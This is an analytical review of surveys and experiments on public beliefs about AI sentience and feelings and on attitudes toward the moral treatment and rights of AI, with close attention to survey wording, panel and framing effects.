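|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 36.5 | 31.9 |

The average rating of 36.5 for feelings is compatible with only 18.8% of respondents in the same survey saying that sentient AI existed. If everyone who answered yes had rated AI's feelings at 100 and everyone who answered no had rated them at 0, the unsure respondents would have needed an average of about 45 to produce the overall mean, which is roughly where we would expect unsure people to put the slider. In reality, some people who answered no must have given ratings above 0, perhaps because they were not entirely certain.

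Language models got lower ratings than robots/AIs on all four faculties, which is surprising because they attracted the most attention in 2023. One possible reason is that AIMS defines "robots/AIs" so broadly that a respondent could picture a humanoid robot from a film, even though the question was about current systems. Another is that the supplement defined language models as "algorithms" that process text after training on very large datasets, which may have made them sound more mechanical. The first explanation would be a content effect, because people would be rating different things, while the second would be closer to a wording effect, at least for respondents who already knew how chatbots worked. We cannot tell from this comparison how much each explanation contributes, because the two surveys had different respondents and questions.

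The supplement asked about ten other faculties. Respondents gave language models average ratings of 51.4 for being friendly with humans, 46.3 for awareness of their situation, 42.8 for having their own motivations and 41.1 for self-awareness, all well above the 31.9 for feelings. Most of Dreksler and colleagues' respondents thought sentience required self-awareness. AIMS respondents who ignored the survey's definition and assumed the same would have been answering about a faculty that people attribute to AI more readily than feelings. This could have raised the number who said that sentient AI existed.

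Colombatto and colleagues found an even wider gap between thinking and feeling. Their respondents rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The ratings averaged 59.4 for intelligence and 12.3 for experience. People who rated ChatGPT higher on experience also tended to rate it higher on consciousness, and this relationship was much stronger than the one between intelligence and consciousness. So respondents who called ChatGPT somewhat conscious probably meant more than that it was intelligent.

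The two surveys found similar averages for thinking (57.7 and 59.4), but their averages for feeling differ by about 20 points (31.9 and 12.3). Careless respondents could produce this pattern, because people who answer at random average about 50, which raises a low average a lot but barely changes one near the middle. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 people who had failed too many attention questions during a longer task, whereas AIMS relied on a single attention check. But if careful respondents average 12 for feeling, more than half of the AIMS sample would have had to answer at random to raise the average to 32. This is very unlikely, so most of the gap must have other causes. Colombatto and colleagues' questions about resentment and guilt may have lowered their average, since these emotions seem to fit a chatbot less well than "feelings" in general. The samples also differed, and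 the 2024 wave of AIMS suggests that this matters.

### The same questions on two panels

In the 2024 comparison of Ipsos and Prolific samples by Pauketat and colleagues, people on Prolific were less likely to think that sentient AI already existed and much more likely to say that it did not.

| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI exists: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI exists: no | 45% | 64% |
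| Sentient AI exists: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Average mind perception (0–100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| No experience of AI, such as talking to or about it | 48% | 16% |
| Owns an AI or robotic device | 29% | 43% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 47% | 6% |

The two samples differed on most of the survey's items. People on Prolific were slightly more likely than the Ipsos sample to think that sentient AI was possible (41% compared with 35%), but less likely to think that it already existed.

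The averages may differ because the samples contained different kinds of people. To test this, the team used Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' averages into two parts. The first part comes from differences in the groups' make-up. For example, if older people see less mind in AI and one sample is older, that sample should have a lower average. The second part is whatever remains after accounting for the measured traits, which here included age, sex, income, politics, exposure to AI in the media and personal experience of AI.

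The team applied the method to its combined scores rather than to the question about existing sentience. On mind perception, the closest of these scores to that question, the Prolific sample was 5.0 points lower than the Ipsos sample. Based on the measured traits alone, it should have been about 2.2 points higher, mostly because its members had more exposure to AI, which tends to go with seeing more mind in it. The traits therefore left about 7.2 points unexplained. Across the six scores that the team analysed, the traits never explained more than 8% of the gap, and on four of them they predicted a difference in the opposite direction.

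Careless answers do not explain the gap well either. Some people in both samples certainly overclaimed, since 15% of the Ipsos respondents and 32% of the Prolific respondents said they had read a book about AI ethics or moral status. But suppose the Ipsos respondents had the same opinions as the Prolific respondents, except that some of them picked an answer at random. About 27% would have had to answer randomly to raise the share of yes answers from 11% to 17%. That much random answering would have produced about 56% no and 27% not sure, but the actual figures were 45% and 38%. The Ipsos respondents were mainly less willing to rule out sentient AI.

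This leaves traits the team did not measure as a possible cause. People who join Prolific take many academic surveys and may be more used to thinking about what computers can do, but this is only a guess. Whatever the cause, the gap is not evidence that individuals have unstable views, because different people answered identical questions.

Because of this gap, the medians in Colombatto and colleagues' follow-up study and Dreksler and colleagues' survey, which both used Prolific, may be too low for the country as a whole. We cannot correct them by adding a fixed number of points, since nobody has put either question to an Ipsos sample and the AIMS gap varied from item to item. The choice of panel can even change whether a majority denies that any existing AI is sentient. Most people in the Prolific sample did, while most in the Ipsos sample either thought that one was sentient or were not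 sure.

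## The possibility of sentient machines, in principle and in imagined futures

Someone who thinks today's chatbots feel nothing may still expect future machines to have feelings. Researchers have asked the public three questions about such machines: whether AI could ever be sentient, whether and when it will be, and whether a particular imagined system would be.

Lucius Caviola, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, and Brad Saad asked 67 experts about conscious computer systems with at least a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates, which Caviola gives in the PRISM podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, 73% that anyone will ever create one, and 65% that one will exist by 2100. A coherent person's estimates can't rise from one question to the next, because a system that exists by 2100 must have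 been created, and a system that is created must be possible. These estimates constrain opinions about a particular machine less, since a person could be certain that sentient AI will exist by 2100 and still deny that a given robot is sentient.

The public's answers seem less consistent. In the same interview, Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle. But when Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a sample of the public, the median estimate of the chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2100 was 60%.

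### Whether it is possible

The AIMS survey includes a question on whether robots/AIs could ever be sentient. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report the answers from 2023, and Pauketat and colleagues report those from the two 2024 samples. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) reports more sceptical answers from research by Caviola and Ali Ladak, in which participants said whether AI could ever have feelings.

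| Survey | Possible | Not sure | Not possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS 2023 | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| AIMS 2024, Ipsos | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| AIMS 2024, Prolific | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Ladak and Caviola | 25% | 31% | 44% |

The questions are a likelier reason than the choice of panel why Ladak and Caviola found much more scepticism. AIMS respondents had already read many statements about "sentient robots/AIs", and the survey's definition of robots/AIs included virtual copies of human brains. "Feelings" may also be harder to apply to a machine than "sentient". The panel probably doesn't explain the difference, because Pauketat and colleagues list Ladak and Caviola's research among work that used Prolific, and the Prolific sample in AIMS was the most open to sentient AI.

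A person who thinks that AI could never be sentient should also choose "never" when asked when AI will be sentient. In AIMS 2023, 23.8% said that sentient AI was impossible, but only 10.0% chose "never". So at least 13.8% of respondents, more than half of those who called it impossible, gave a number of years or said that AI was already sentient.

This is better evidence of missing views than a gap between two surveys, because the same people gave both answers. But the wording of the question could also explain the answers. It began "If you had to guess, how many years from now" and asked when robots/AIs "will be" sentient, so someone who thought it impossible could have accepted the premise and guessed. Respondents also had to type a special number to say "never", and some may have typed a huge number of years instead. The median forecast of only five years doesn't rule this out, because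 a few enormous numbers would barely have affected it.

Another AIMS result is hard to reconcile with the answers about possibility. Anthis and colleagues report that, on average, people gave sentient AI a 64.1% chance of existing within 100 years. Suppose everyone who thought it possible gave 100% and everyone who thought it impossible gave 0%. The people who were not sure would still have needed to average 68%. Either the unsure people thought that sentient AI would probably arrive, or some people gave a real chance to something they had called impossible. The ordinary use of "impossible" to mean "very unlikely" would not bring the average anywhere near 64%.

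### Whether and when it will arrive

In the fixed-date version of Dreksler and colleagues' forecasting question, respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100. In the fixed-probability version, they gave the years in which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups also estimated the chance that such an AI would never exist. The public answered as follows.

| Version | Question | Median | Mean |
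|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Chance in 2024 | 5% | 16% |
| Fixed date | Chance by 2034 | 30% | 36% |
| Fixed date | Chance by 2100 | 60% | 58% |
| Fixed probability | Year the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2108 |
| Fixed probability | Year the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2179 |
| Fixed probability | Year the chance reaches 90% | 2075 | 2282 |
| Both | Chance of never | 25% | 37% |

The average answers in the fixed-date version are consistent with each other. Respondents gave a 58% chance of arrival by 2100 and a 37% chance of never, which leaves 5% for arrival after 2100. Individual respondents may still have given too much probability to both outcomes.

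The fixed-probability version didn't allow "never" as an answer to its three questions about years. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience can't put the chance that it arrives by any given year above 75%, so they can't truthfully name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. Only people who put the chance of never at 10% or less can do that. At least half of the public put it at 25% or more. Most of these people must have typed a year anyway, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts too early.

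The two versions seem to produce conflicting answers about the later part of the century. At least half of the fixed-probability group said the chance would reach 90% by 2075, but at least half of the fixed-date group put the chance at 60% or less by 2100. The two groups should have held similar opinions, yet their answers could agree only if practically everyone above the median in the fixed-date group gave at least 90%, which seems unlikely.

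Dreksler and colleagues nevertheless found no significant difference between the versions, because they compared only the year when a smooth curve fitted to each person's answers reached 50%, with the public and AI researchers pooled. Two versions can give similar results at the 50% point and still differ at the 90% point. The difference is also poor evidence that people lack views, because even someone with exact and stable probabilities would have had to misreport them in the fixed-probability version.

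Caviola argues that people are more open to AI sentience when asked about it in the abstract, and cites median estimates of a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by the end of the century. Those figures match the fixed-probability version of the question. The fixed-date version gave a median of 60% by 2100, which makes the contrast between people's forecasts and their scepticism about particular machines much smaller.

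It also makes the forecasts easier to reconcile with the answers about possibility. At least half of the fixed-date group gave a probability of 60% or more for 2100, so they must think AI with subjective experience is possible. In the Prolific sample of AIMS 2024, 41% said sentient AI was possible and 34% were not sure. If opinions were the same in both samples, the people who said it was possible and about a quarter of those who were unsure would be enough to make up that half. With Ladak and Caviola's figures of 25% and 31%, it would take four in five of the unsure, which is much less plausible. Their question was probably about something that people find harder to believe in.

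### Whether pleasure and pain make people more sceptical

The supplement to Dreksler and colleagues' survey suggests what that might be. Near the start of the survey, respondents gave the earliest year when an AI would be more likely than not to have each of eight mental capacities. They could choose 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" or "never". About 800 members of the public answered for all eight, including the five below.

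| Capacity | 2024 | Never |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 59% | 6% |
| Subjective experience | 18% | 24% |
| Self-awareness | 11% | 31% |
| Valenced experience, such as pleasure or pain | 6% | 47% |
| Emotions | 5% | 52% |

The answer "never" here meant only that the chance of AI emotions would never exceed 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% should have chosen "never".

The 44% who told Ladak and Caviola that AI could never have feelings are close to the 47% and 52% who chose "never" for valenced experience and emotions. AIMS seems to be the outlier, since only 25% of its Prolific sample said that sentient AI was impossible, even though its definition of sentience is nearly the same as Dreksler and colleagues' definition of valenced experience. The answer options alone could explain the difference. If about two thirds of the people who answered "not sure" in AIMS put the chance below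 50%, counting them would raise the AIMS figure to 47%.

Dreksler and colleagues conclude that drawing attention to pain, suffering and emotions makes people more sceptical. The table doesn't quite establish this, because subjective experience doesn't have to be valenced, meaning that it feels good or bad. At least 23% of the public chose "never" for valenced experience but not for subjective experience, which is a consistent position. AI researchers gave a median chance of 70% for AI with subjective experience by 2100, compared with 40% for AI that could experience pain and suffering. Both gaps seem to arise because the questions asked about different things.

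A better test would keep the capacity the same and change only how much its definition mentions pain. The survey came close to this by accident. Respondents first saw a short definition of subjective experience that did not mention pleasure or pain, and 54% of the public chose 2024 or 2034 as the year when AI would be more likely than not to have it. Respondents later read the longer definition, which gave pleasure and pain as examples, and at least half of the fixed-date group then put the chance by 2034 at 30% or less.

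Their scepticism may have increased because of the longer definition, but the answer options had changed too. The earlier question had no options between 2034 and "2100 or later", so a person who expected subjective experience in 2050 may have rounded down to 2034. Randomly assigning people to definitions with and without the examples would show whether the longer definition made them more sceptical.

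### A colleague called Emma

Asking about one imagined machine avoids some of these problems, because everyone reads the same description. Ladak and Caviola did this in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports one main experiment and four supplementary ones with a total of 3,455 participants.

In the PRISM interview, Caviola describes the main experiment. Over 1,000 US adults imagined living in 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, in a one-hour video call. Emma was warm and friendly, a little shy at first, and talked about her life and dreams. Participants learned only afterwards that she was an AI designed to be indistinguishable from a human in behaviour, appearance and expression of feelings. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human have "real feelings".

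In Caviola's rough figures, the human scored close to 100, the chimpanzee a little less, the ant about 45 and ChatGPT about 10. Emma's rating depended on which of six descriptions a participant had read. Each of the first five includes everything in the ones before it.

| What participants read about Emma | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One video call with a human-like AI | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that she has real feelings | Higher, but well below the ant |
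| Daily contact for a year and a strong emotional bond | Slightly higher, still below the ant |
| Her mind is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below the ant |
| She has a robotic body that looks and moves like a human's | About the same as the ant |
| She is a childhood friend whose brain surgeons replaced with chips, neuron by neuron | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

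In the last description, Emma was born human and chose the surgery. She confirms at each step that she still feels the same, and afterwards she has her original body and memories. The experts still agree that she is conscious, and the emotional bond remains. Ladak and Caviola found that this gradual transition had the largest effect.

They describe the public as deeply sceptical because even the most advanced systems scored about the same as an ant. They may overstate this, since an average of 45 is near the middle of the scale and 64% of British adults told Public First that ants could feel pain. Caviola replies that people spend little time or money on the welfare of ants. That is reasonable evidence of how little ants matter to people, but people can believe that ants feel something and still not care. Each addition to the story had a modest effect, but together the first four raised Emma's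 average from a little above 10 to about 45.

Caviola's *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* summarises an earlier version of the research, which set the story in 2200 and included expert agreement from the start. In the simplest description, 70% of participants attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma. Another description gave Emma a biological body and, in place of a brain, a chip holding an exact replica of a human brain. Participants still rated her only about as sentient as an ant.

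The friend with the replaced brain ends up in almost the same physical state, with a chip inside a living human body, but she scored higher than the ant. People may therefore care about her history as well as what she is made of. This comparison is tentative because the two cases come from separate experiments with different participants, and the friend's story also changes how the participant knows her.

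Expert opinion had a surprisingly small effect. Participants were asked to assume that every philosopher, neuroscientist and AI researcher agreed that Emma had real feelings, and most still gave her a low rating. In one comparison, the average rating was apparently about 14 with expert endorsement and about 9 without it. (Caviola's text assigns these numbers to the opposite groups, but says that endorsement raised the ratings.) Participants who think AI feelings are impossible may have concluded that the experts of 2100 were all wrong.

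Participants can reject an even more direct statement. Carter Allen and Caviola described a "digital human" as having exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as a biological human, but participants attributed only about half as much sentience to it. Stating a missing fact in the question therefore helps only if respondents accept it. When they don't, their answers about an imagined machine partly reflect whether they think such a machine is possible.

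### Which of these effects are content effects

Each addition to Emma's story tells participants something new about her or their relationship with her, so the versions differ in more than wording. Whether that information should change a participant's answer depends on what they think is required to have feelings.

The brain copy is the clearest case of a content effect. According to functionalism, a theory that about a third of philosophers accept, mental states depend on what a system does, not what it is made of. A functionalist could consistently rate an AI that only imitates human behaviour low and an exact copy of a human brain near 100. Someone who thinks that feelings require living tissue could also consistently rate both at 0. Many participants mentioned Emma's lack of biology as a reason for their doubts.

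Expert agreement is also a content effect. It gives participants evidence about Emma without changing her. A person with a policy of trusting experts on consciousness should raise their rating, but one who thinks experts know nothing about it should not.

The robotic body is relevant to anyone who thinks feelings require a body. For other people, it may only make Emma easier to picture as a person. The averages don't separate these reactions. The gradual transition has the same ambiguity. It gives Emma a human past and continuous memories, which some people could reasonably treat as evidence that her feelings survived the operation. It also makes her a childhood friend, and people may not want to say that a friend has stopped feeling anything.

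The emotional bond is the most doubtful case, because an attachment to Emma is not itself evidence that she has feelings. If the attachment raised the ratings, participants were probably responding to something they would not defend as a reason if they saw the two descriptions side by side. A year of daily contact, by contrast, would show people much more of Emma's behaviour, and a colleague who stays convincing for a year is more impressive than one who does so for an hour. Ladak and Caviola added the contact and the bond together, so we don't know which one had the effect. A version with a year of daily but unfriendly contact would help separate them.

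The gap between forecasts and ratings of Emma also comes mostly from differences in what people were asked. Caviola attributes it to abstract versus concrete framing, but the two tasks differ in almost everything. In the forecasts, people estimated the chance that at least one AI would have subjective experience. In the vignettes, they rated how far Emma had real feelings. Emma was also built to imitate humans, so her tears and laughter are weaker evidence of feeling than a human's would be. A person could think both that some AI will probably have subjective experience by 2100 and that Emma only imitates feelings.

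Some of the gap may still come from a failure of imagination. Caviola suggests that participants find it hard to picture an AI that is indistinguishable from a human, and may imagine one that is slightly robotic. If so, they are rating a different machine from the one described. People are also poor at predicting how they will feel, so spending a year with a real Emma might affect them more than reading a sentence about one.

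### The split over advanced systems

The averages hide wide disagreement. Many participants rated the more advanced versions of Emma very low, while others rated them very high. A statement such as "people think that Emma is about as conscious as an ant" may therefore reflect the view of very few people.

Suppose 44 in 100 people think that AI can never have feelings, as in Ladak and Caviola's earlier results, and rate the embodied Emma 0. The other 56 would have to give Emma an average rating of about 80 for the overall average to be 45. That average would match the ant's, but most people would see Emma either as a machine with no feelings or as something close to a person.

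Caviola takes the split as a warning that society could divide sharply over AI consciousness, and says that many participants remained very sceptical across all conditions. Every group did contain many sceptics, but each participant read only one description of Emma, so the study can't show whether any individual would have remained sceptical across conditions. For example, the people who gave 0 to the Emma of the video call might not have given 0 to the friend with the replaced brain.

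A wide spread of ratings can also come from people who have no view. If everyone clicked a random point on the scale, the average would be about 50 and the ratings would run from 0 to 100. As Emma's story gets stranger, more participants may guess, which would raise the average and the spread. Guessing alone would not make ratings cluster at the two ends, so the more they cluster there, the more likely it is that people are expressing real convictions.

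Even a cluster of answers at the ends of the scale could come partly from snap judgements. Ladak and Caviola could detect these by showing the same participants the same description again a few weeks later.

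## Moral concern, protection and rights

People's views on how Emma should be treated may not follow from how much they think she feels. Someone might object to a colleague hitting her while believing she feels nothing, or oppose letting her vote while believing she feels as much as a human. Support for better treatment of AI falls steeply as survey questions move from cruelty to citizenship. In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 71.1% of people with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment, while about 38% supported legal rights for them.

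### What people would grant, and what they would demand

Someone may object to torturing a robot because the robot suffers, because onlookers find it upsetting, or because people who enjoy it may go on to hurt animals. Only the first reason implies that the robot has moral status. Respect for robots is an even vaguer idea and may mean only good manners.

Welfare protection means that society looks after a being's interests, as when it bans dog fighting. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, which companies already have. Standing is the ability to bring a lawsuit. Political rights, such as voting, give their holder some power over everyone else. Duties are what the AI would owe to others.

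A person can consistently accept some of these and reject the rest. Dogs are legally protected but aren't legal persons, and companies are legal persons although nobody thinks they feel pain.

Dreksler and colleagues asked about most of these notions in one survey, so their results can be compared without mixing different panels and answer scales. Respondents imagined being confident that an AI system had subjective experience, then judged what the system should have or do. About 340 members of the public answered each item.

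| An AI with subjective experience should | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all other beings well | 85% | 6% |
| Answer for its actions | 77% | 10% |
| Receive care and protection, as pets do | 55% | 24% |
| Have "computing rights", such as energy and updates | 49% | 29% |
| Receive the same respect and treatment as other people | 49% | 33% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 28% |
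| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% |
| Have the autonomy to act free of others' control | 33% | 51% |

More people agreed than disagreed with every form of protection, but opponents outnumbered supporters on the two items that would give an AI power or independence. AI researchers showed a similar pattern, although only 35% supported computing rights.

Support for respect was 49% in Dreksler and colleagues' survey and 71.1% in AIMS. Part of the gap comes from how AIMS counts responses. Excluding people who chose the middle option or "I don't know" raises Dreksler and colleagues' figure to 60%. The rest may come from their wording, "the same as other people", which sets a much higher bar than respect alone.

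Fewer people support legal status for AI than legal protection. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults about protection, personhood and standing for nine groups, including animals, corporations, people in the far future, and AI that can feel pleasure or pain. Only about a third endorsed personhood and standing for such AI in at least some cases. Martínez and Winter conclude that ordinary people, like the law, do not base legal status solely on the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. This would explain why majorities want respect for sentient AI but not legal rights.

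Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) found a similar divide in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*. They asked 1,270 online users about eleven rights that autonomous machines might one day have. Respondents mostly opposed the rights but favoured a right against cruel treatment.

Some of these respondents also read corrective messages, which either described non-human entities that already hold rights or refuted myths about the proposal. Both kinds made people more positive. If someone opposes robot rights because he thinks they would include the vote, and changes his answer on learning that they need not, he may have had a definite view all along but misunderstood the proposal. The examples of other rights holders are harder to classify, because a reader who already knew that companies can own property was only being reminded of it.

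Duties got more support than any protection or right. Accountability for AI had 77% support and the autonomy to act freely had 33%, so at least 44% of the public would hold an AI accountable without giving it that autonomy. This isn't necessarily unfair, since soldiers and employees also answer for what they do under someone else's control. People may also have read the questions about duties as questions about safety, because an AI that treats others well is good for humans whether or not it feels anything.

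Wanting AI to serve humans also seems compatible with caring about it. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports two clusters of attitudes in the 2023 AIMS supplement. People who saw more risk in AI tended to show less concern for its treatment and less trust in it. But agreement that AI should be subservient was not clearly related to either cluster.

In December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 British adults how much responsibility people have to treat an artificial general intelligence well, and 53% said a great deal or a fair amount. YouGov described such a system as one that can think and learn like a human, but did not mention feelings. Some respondents may think that a human-like intellect is enough to create duties, while others may have assumed that feelings come with it.

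Few respondents expected people to meet this responsibility. If an AI could think or feel like a human, 15% thought people would treat it well and 50% thought they would treat it poorly. Similarly, 15% expected a superintelligent AI to treat humans well and 42% expected it to treat them poorly.

### The word "sentient"

The AIMS team put several of the same statements to two national samples in 2023. The main survey referred to "sentient robots/AIs", while the supplement omitted "sentient".

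| Statement | "Robots/AIs" | "Sentient robots/AIs" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% | 15.7 points |
| They deserve respectful treatment | 55.7% | 71.1% | 15.4 points |
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% | 18.9 points |
| Support for campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% | 2.8 points |

If the two samples held the same opinions, at least 15.4% of people would have answered the respect item differently with the other wording. The upper limit is 73.2% (2 − 0.557 − 0.711).

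That upper limit would require 44.3% of people to respect AIs only if they are sentient, and 28.9% to respect AIs in general but not sentient ones. The second position is strange, although someone who was afraid of sentient AI might hold it. If nobody held it, exactly 15.4% would have changed their answer, and the word "sentient" would have made no difference to the other 84.6%.

These limits may not hold because the team did not randomly assign people to the two surveys and ran the supplement a few weeks later. The gap would also change if one version led more people to choose "no opinion".

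The surrounding questions are a bigger problem. In the main survey, statements about how to treat AIs came first. In the supplement, people first answered questions about the risks of AI, safety practices and the pace of development. Pauketat and colleagues describe this as a comparison between a clear moral framing and a clear safety framing. They put the moral items late in the supplement to keep them from affecting the safety answers. But the safety questions may have affected the moral answers, since people may feel less inclined to respect AI just after considering whether it will cause human extinction.

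The campaign item is some evidence that this doesn't explain everything. If the safety questions had made people generally less sympathetic to AI, support for campaigns should also have been much lower in the supplement, but it was only 2.8 points lower. People who had been thinking about AI risks may have taken "exploitation" to mean criminals exploiting AI, which anyone might want to campaign against, though this is only a guess. Opposition to public campaigns in general could also have lowered support in the main survey.

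People could still have views on the matter even if the word "sentient" caused the whole difference in answers. Someone who thinks no existing AI is sentient will probably take "robots/AIs" to mean machines such as chatbots and robot vacuum cleaners, and "sentient robots/AIs" to mean imaginary machines with feelings. They could see the two statements about damage side by side and still answer them differently, so for them the difference is a content effect.

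Torture is a harder case, because the word normally implies a victim who can suffer. One respondent might therefore assume that both versions refer to sentient machines and give the same answer. Another might picture someone kicking a robot that feels nothing, and see nothing wrong with it. A third might say yes to the first version and no to the second without being able to explain why. Only the third person's answers would suggest that the respondent has no view on the question.

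Dreksler and colleagues provide a better comparison because they asked the same 765 members of the public about AI both with and without subjective experience. Respondents said whether society should protect the welfare of each of six groups for its own sake.

| Group | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 1% |
| Animals | 91% | 3% |
| The environment | 91% | 4% |
| Business corporations and organisations | 49% | 29% |
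| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 32% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 53% |

Subjective experience added 21 points to support for protecting AI. Since each person rated both kinds, at least 21% must have supported protecting AI with subjective experience but not AI without it, which is the kind of distinction a content effect requires. The gap is slightly larger than the one for respect in AIMS. This suggests that feelings matter to many people, and that the word "sentient" could plausibly have produced a gap of that size without any influence from the surrounding questions.

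Subjective experience can't be all that matters to respondents, since 22% would protect AI that lacks it and about half would protect businesses for their own sake. Some may value organisations or ecosystems in themselves, as many philosophers value ecosystems. Others may have overlooked the phrase "for their own sake" and thought of benefits to people, such as jobs or clean water. Dreksler and colleagues also defined protecting welfare as protecting a group's "rights, interests, and/or well-being", which makes it easier to say yes for a company.

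The AIMS supplement also shows that people can think AIs deserve respect without believing they are sentient. Among those with an opinion, 55.7% thought AIs deserve respect, although only about a fifth of the public thought any existing AI was sentient. Most of those who agreed must have had manners, caution or future machines in mind, or been unsure whether AI feels anything.

### How sure people need to be

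The statements about AI with subjective experience leave out the uncertainty people would face with a real system. Dreksler and colleagues therefore asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67% and the mean was 62%. A quarter of respondents answered 40% or lower, and another quarter answered 83% or higher.

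In the same survey, no more than a quarter of the public put the chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 above 25%, and no more than a quarter had a threshold of 25% or below. Everyone else had a threshold higher than their probability estimate, so at most half the public could have thought that any AI of the time met their own standard. The real share was probably far smaller. A person with one definite view could therefore support protecting sentient AI and oppose giving any consideration to ChatGPT.

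Some philosophers would object to such a high threshold. A 10% chance that a system is suffering seems like reason enough to take an easy precaution that would prevent it. But "at least some moral consideration" is vague, and respondents may have pictured something more demanding, such as legal rights.

The supplement used three conditional statements to try to remove the uncertainty about language models. The statements were that if a large language model develops the capacity to suffer, we must avoid causing unnecessary suffering, pay more attention to its welfare, and respect its personhood. Pauketat and colleagues describe people as somewhat concerned about the potential suffering of language models.

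Agreeing with each of the three statements commits a person to something very different. Someone who rejects the first would have to be content with causing suffering for no reason, but someone could easily reject the third and still care a great deal about suffering. The team averages the answers to make its index of concern about language models, which hides whether people draw this distinction.

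### Which machines people care about

In the main AIMS survey, respondents also rated how much moral concern they should show for different types of AI. Exact digital copies of human brains had the highest average rating, at 3.43 out of 5, and AI characters in video games had the lowest, at 2.46.

This order makes sense if people care about AIs roughly in proportion to how human their minds are. It also suggests that respondents paid attention to what they were rating, since random answers would have averaged about 3 for every type. If half the sample had answered at random, the other half would have needed averages of about 3.9 for brain copies and 1.9 for game characters to produce the published figures. The one-point gap could therefore mean that people with real opinions distinguish strongly between the two while others answered at random, or that most people distinguish only slightly.

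Participants in Ladak and Caviola's experiments thought that even an exact digital copy of a human brain had about as much feeling as an ant. This is compatible with brain copies ranking first in a list of AIs, because they only need to seem more deserving than the other AIs. A respondent could also doubt that a brain copy feels anything but want to be careful with it in case it does.

### Autonomous AI and sentient AI

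Films and news stories tend to treat machines that feel and machines that act on their own as the same thing. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 US adults.

Participants read about Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up. In the first experiment, half read that Corion could turn itself on, set its own goals and act independently, and the other half read that it could do none of these things. The autonomous Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze came in, stopped its calculations and read about wind instead. In the second experiment, Corion either felt intense pleasure at the breeze or felt nothing. In the third and fourth experiments, Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

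In the first two experiments, everyone then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Finally, participants rated Corion's mind and answered questions about how people should treat robots and AIs in general.

The table shows the effect of each description on two average scores. "Moral treatment" averages answers to statements about AIs, including that they deserve respect, and "scope of justice" averages answers to statements including that fairness applies to AIs. Effects are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' means divided by the typical spread of answers within them. The figures for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

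| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: moral treatment | Autonomy: scope of justice | Sentience: moral treatment | Sentience: scope of justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.44 | 0.33 | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | – | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

These effects are small. With a *d* of 0.28, a randomly chosen person who read about a sentient Corion would show more concern than one who read about a non-sentient Corion about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description made no difference. The effects of sentience on moral treatment in experiment 2 and of autonomy on scope of justice in experiment 3 narrowly missed statistical significance.

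Describing Corion as sentient and describing it as autonomous had fairly similar effects on moral concern, though sentience had the greater effect in the larger experiments. Pauketat and colleagues conclude from a combined analysis that sentience has a larger effect than autonomy, with average *d* values of 0.90 and 0.70, but those averages cover seven outcomes, including how much mind people saw in Corion, which both descriptions affected very strongly.

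The effects of autonomy and sentience were also not additive in experiment 4. People showed the least concern for Corion when it had neither quality, but they showed no more concern when it had both than when it had one. Perhaps either quality is enough to make people think of a machine as somebody instead of something. Or describing Corion as unable to act or feel may have pushed concern below its usual level. Adding a group that read nothing about either quality would help to tell these explanations apart.

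Unlike with Emma, participants mostly accepted that Corion was sentient when the description said it had feelings. They rated its capacity to feel and sense at 69 out of 100, compared with 6 when the description did not give it feelings. People who read about Emma knew she was an imitation of a human, so they had more reason to suspect that her feelings were faked. Corion's ratings may also partly reflect people repeating what they had just read.

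Participants also inferred sentience from autonomy and vice versa. In experiment 1, participants read nothing about whether Corion could feel, but they rated the autonomous version about 30 points higher for sentience. In experiment 2, participants rated the sentient version about 37 points higher for autonomy. Adding "sentient" to a survey question may therefore lead respondents to assume that the AI is also autonomous, and the AIMS gap could partly reflect respect for machines that make their own decisions.

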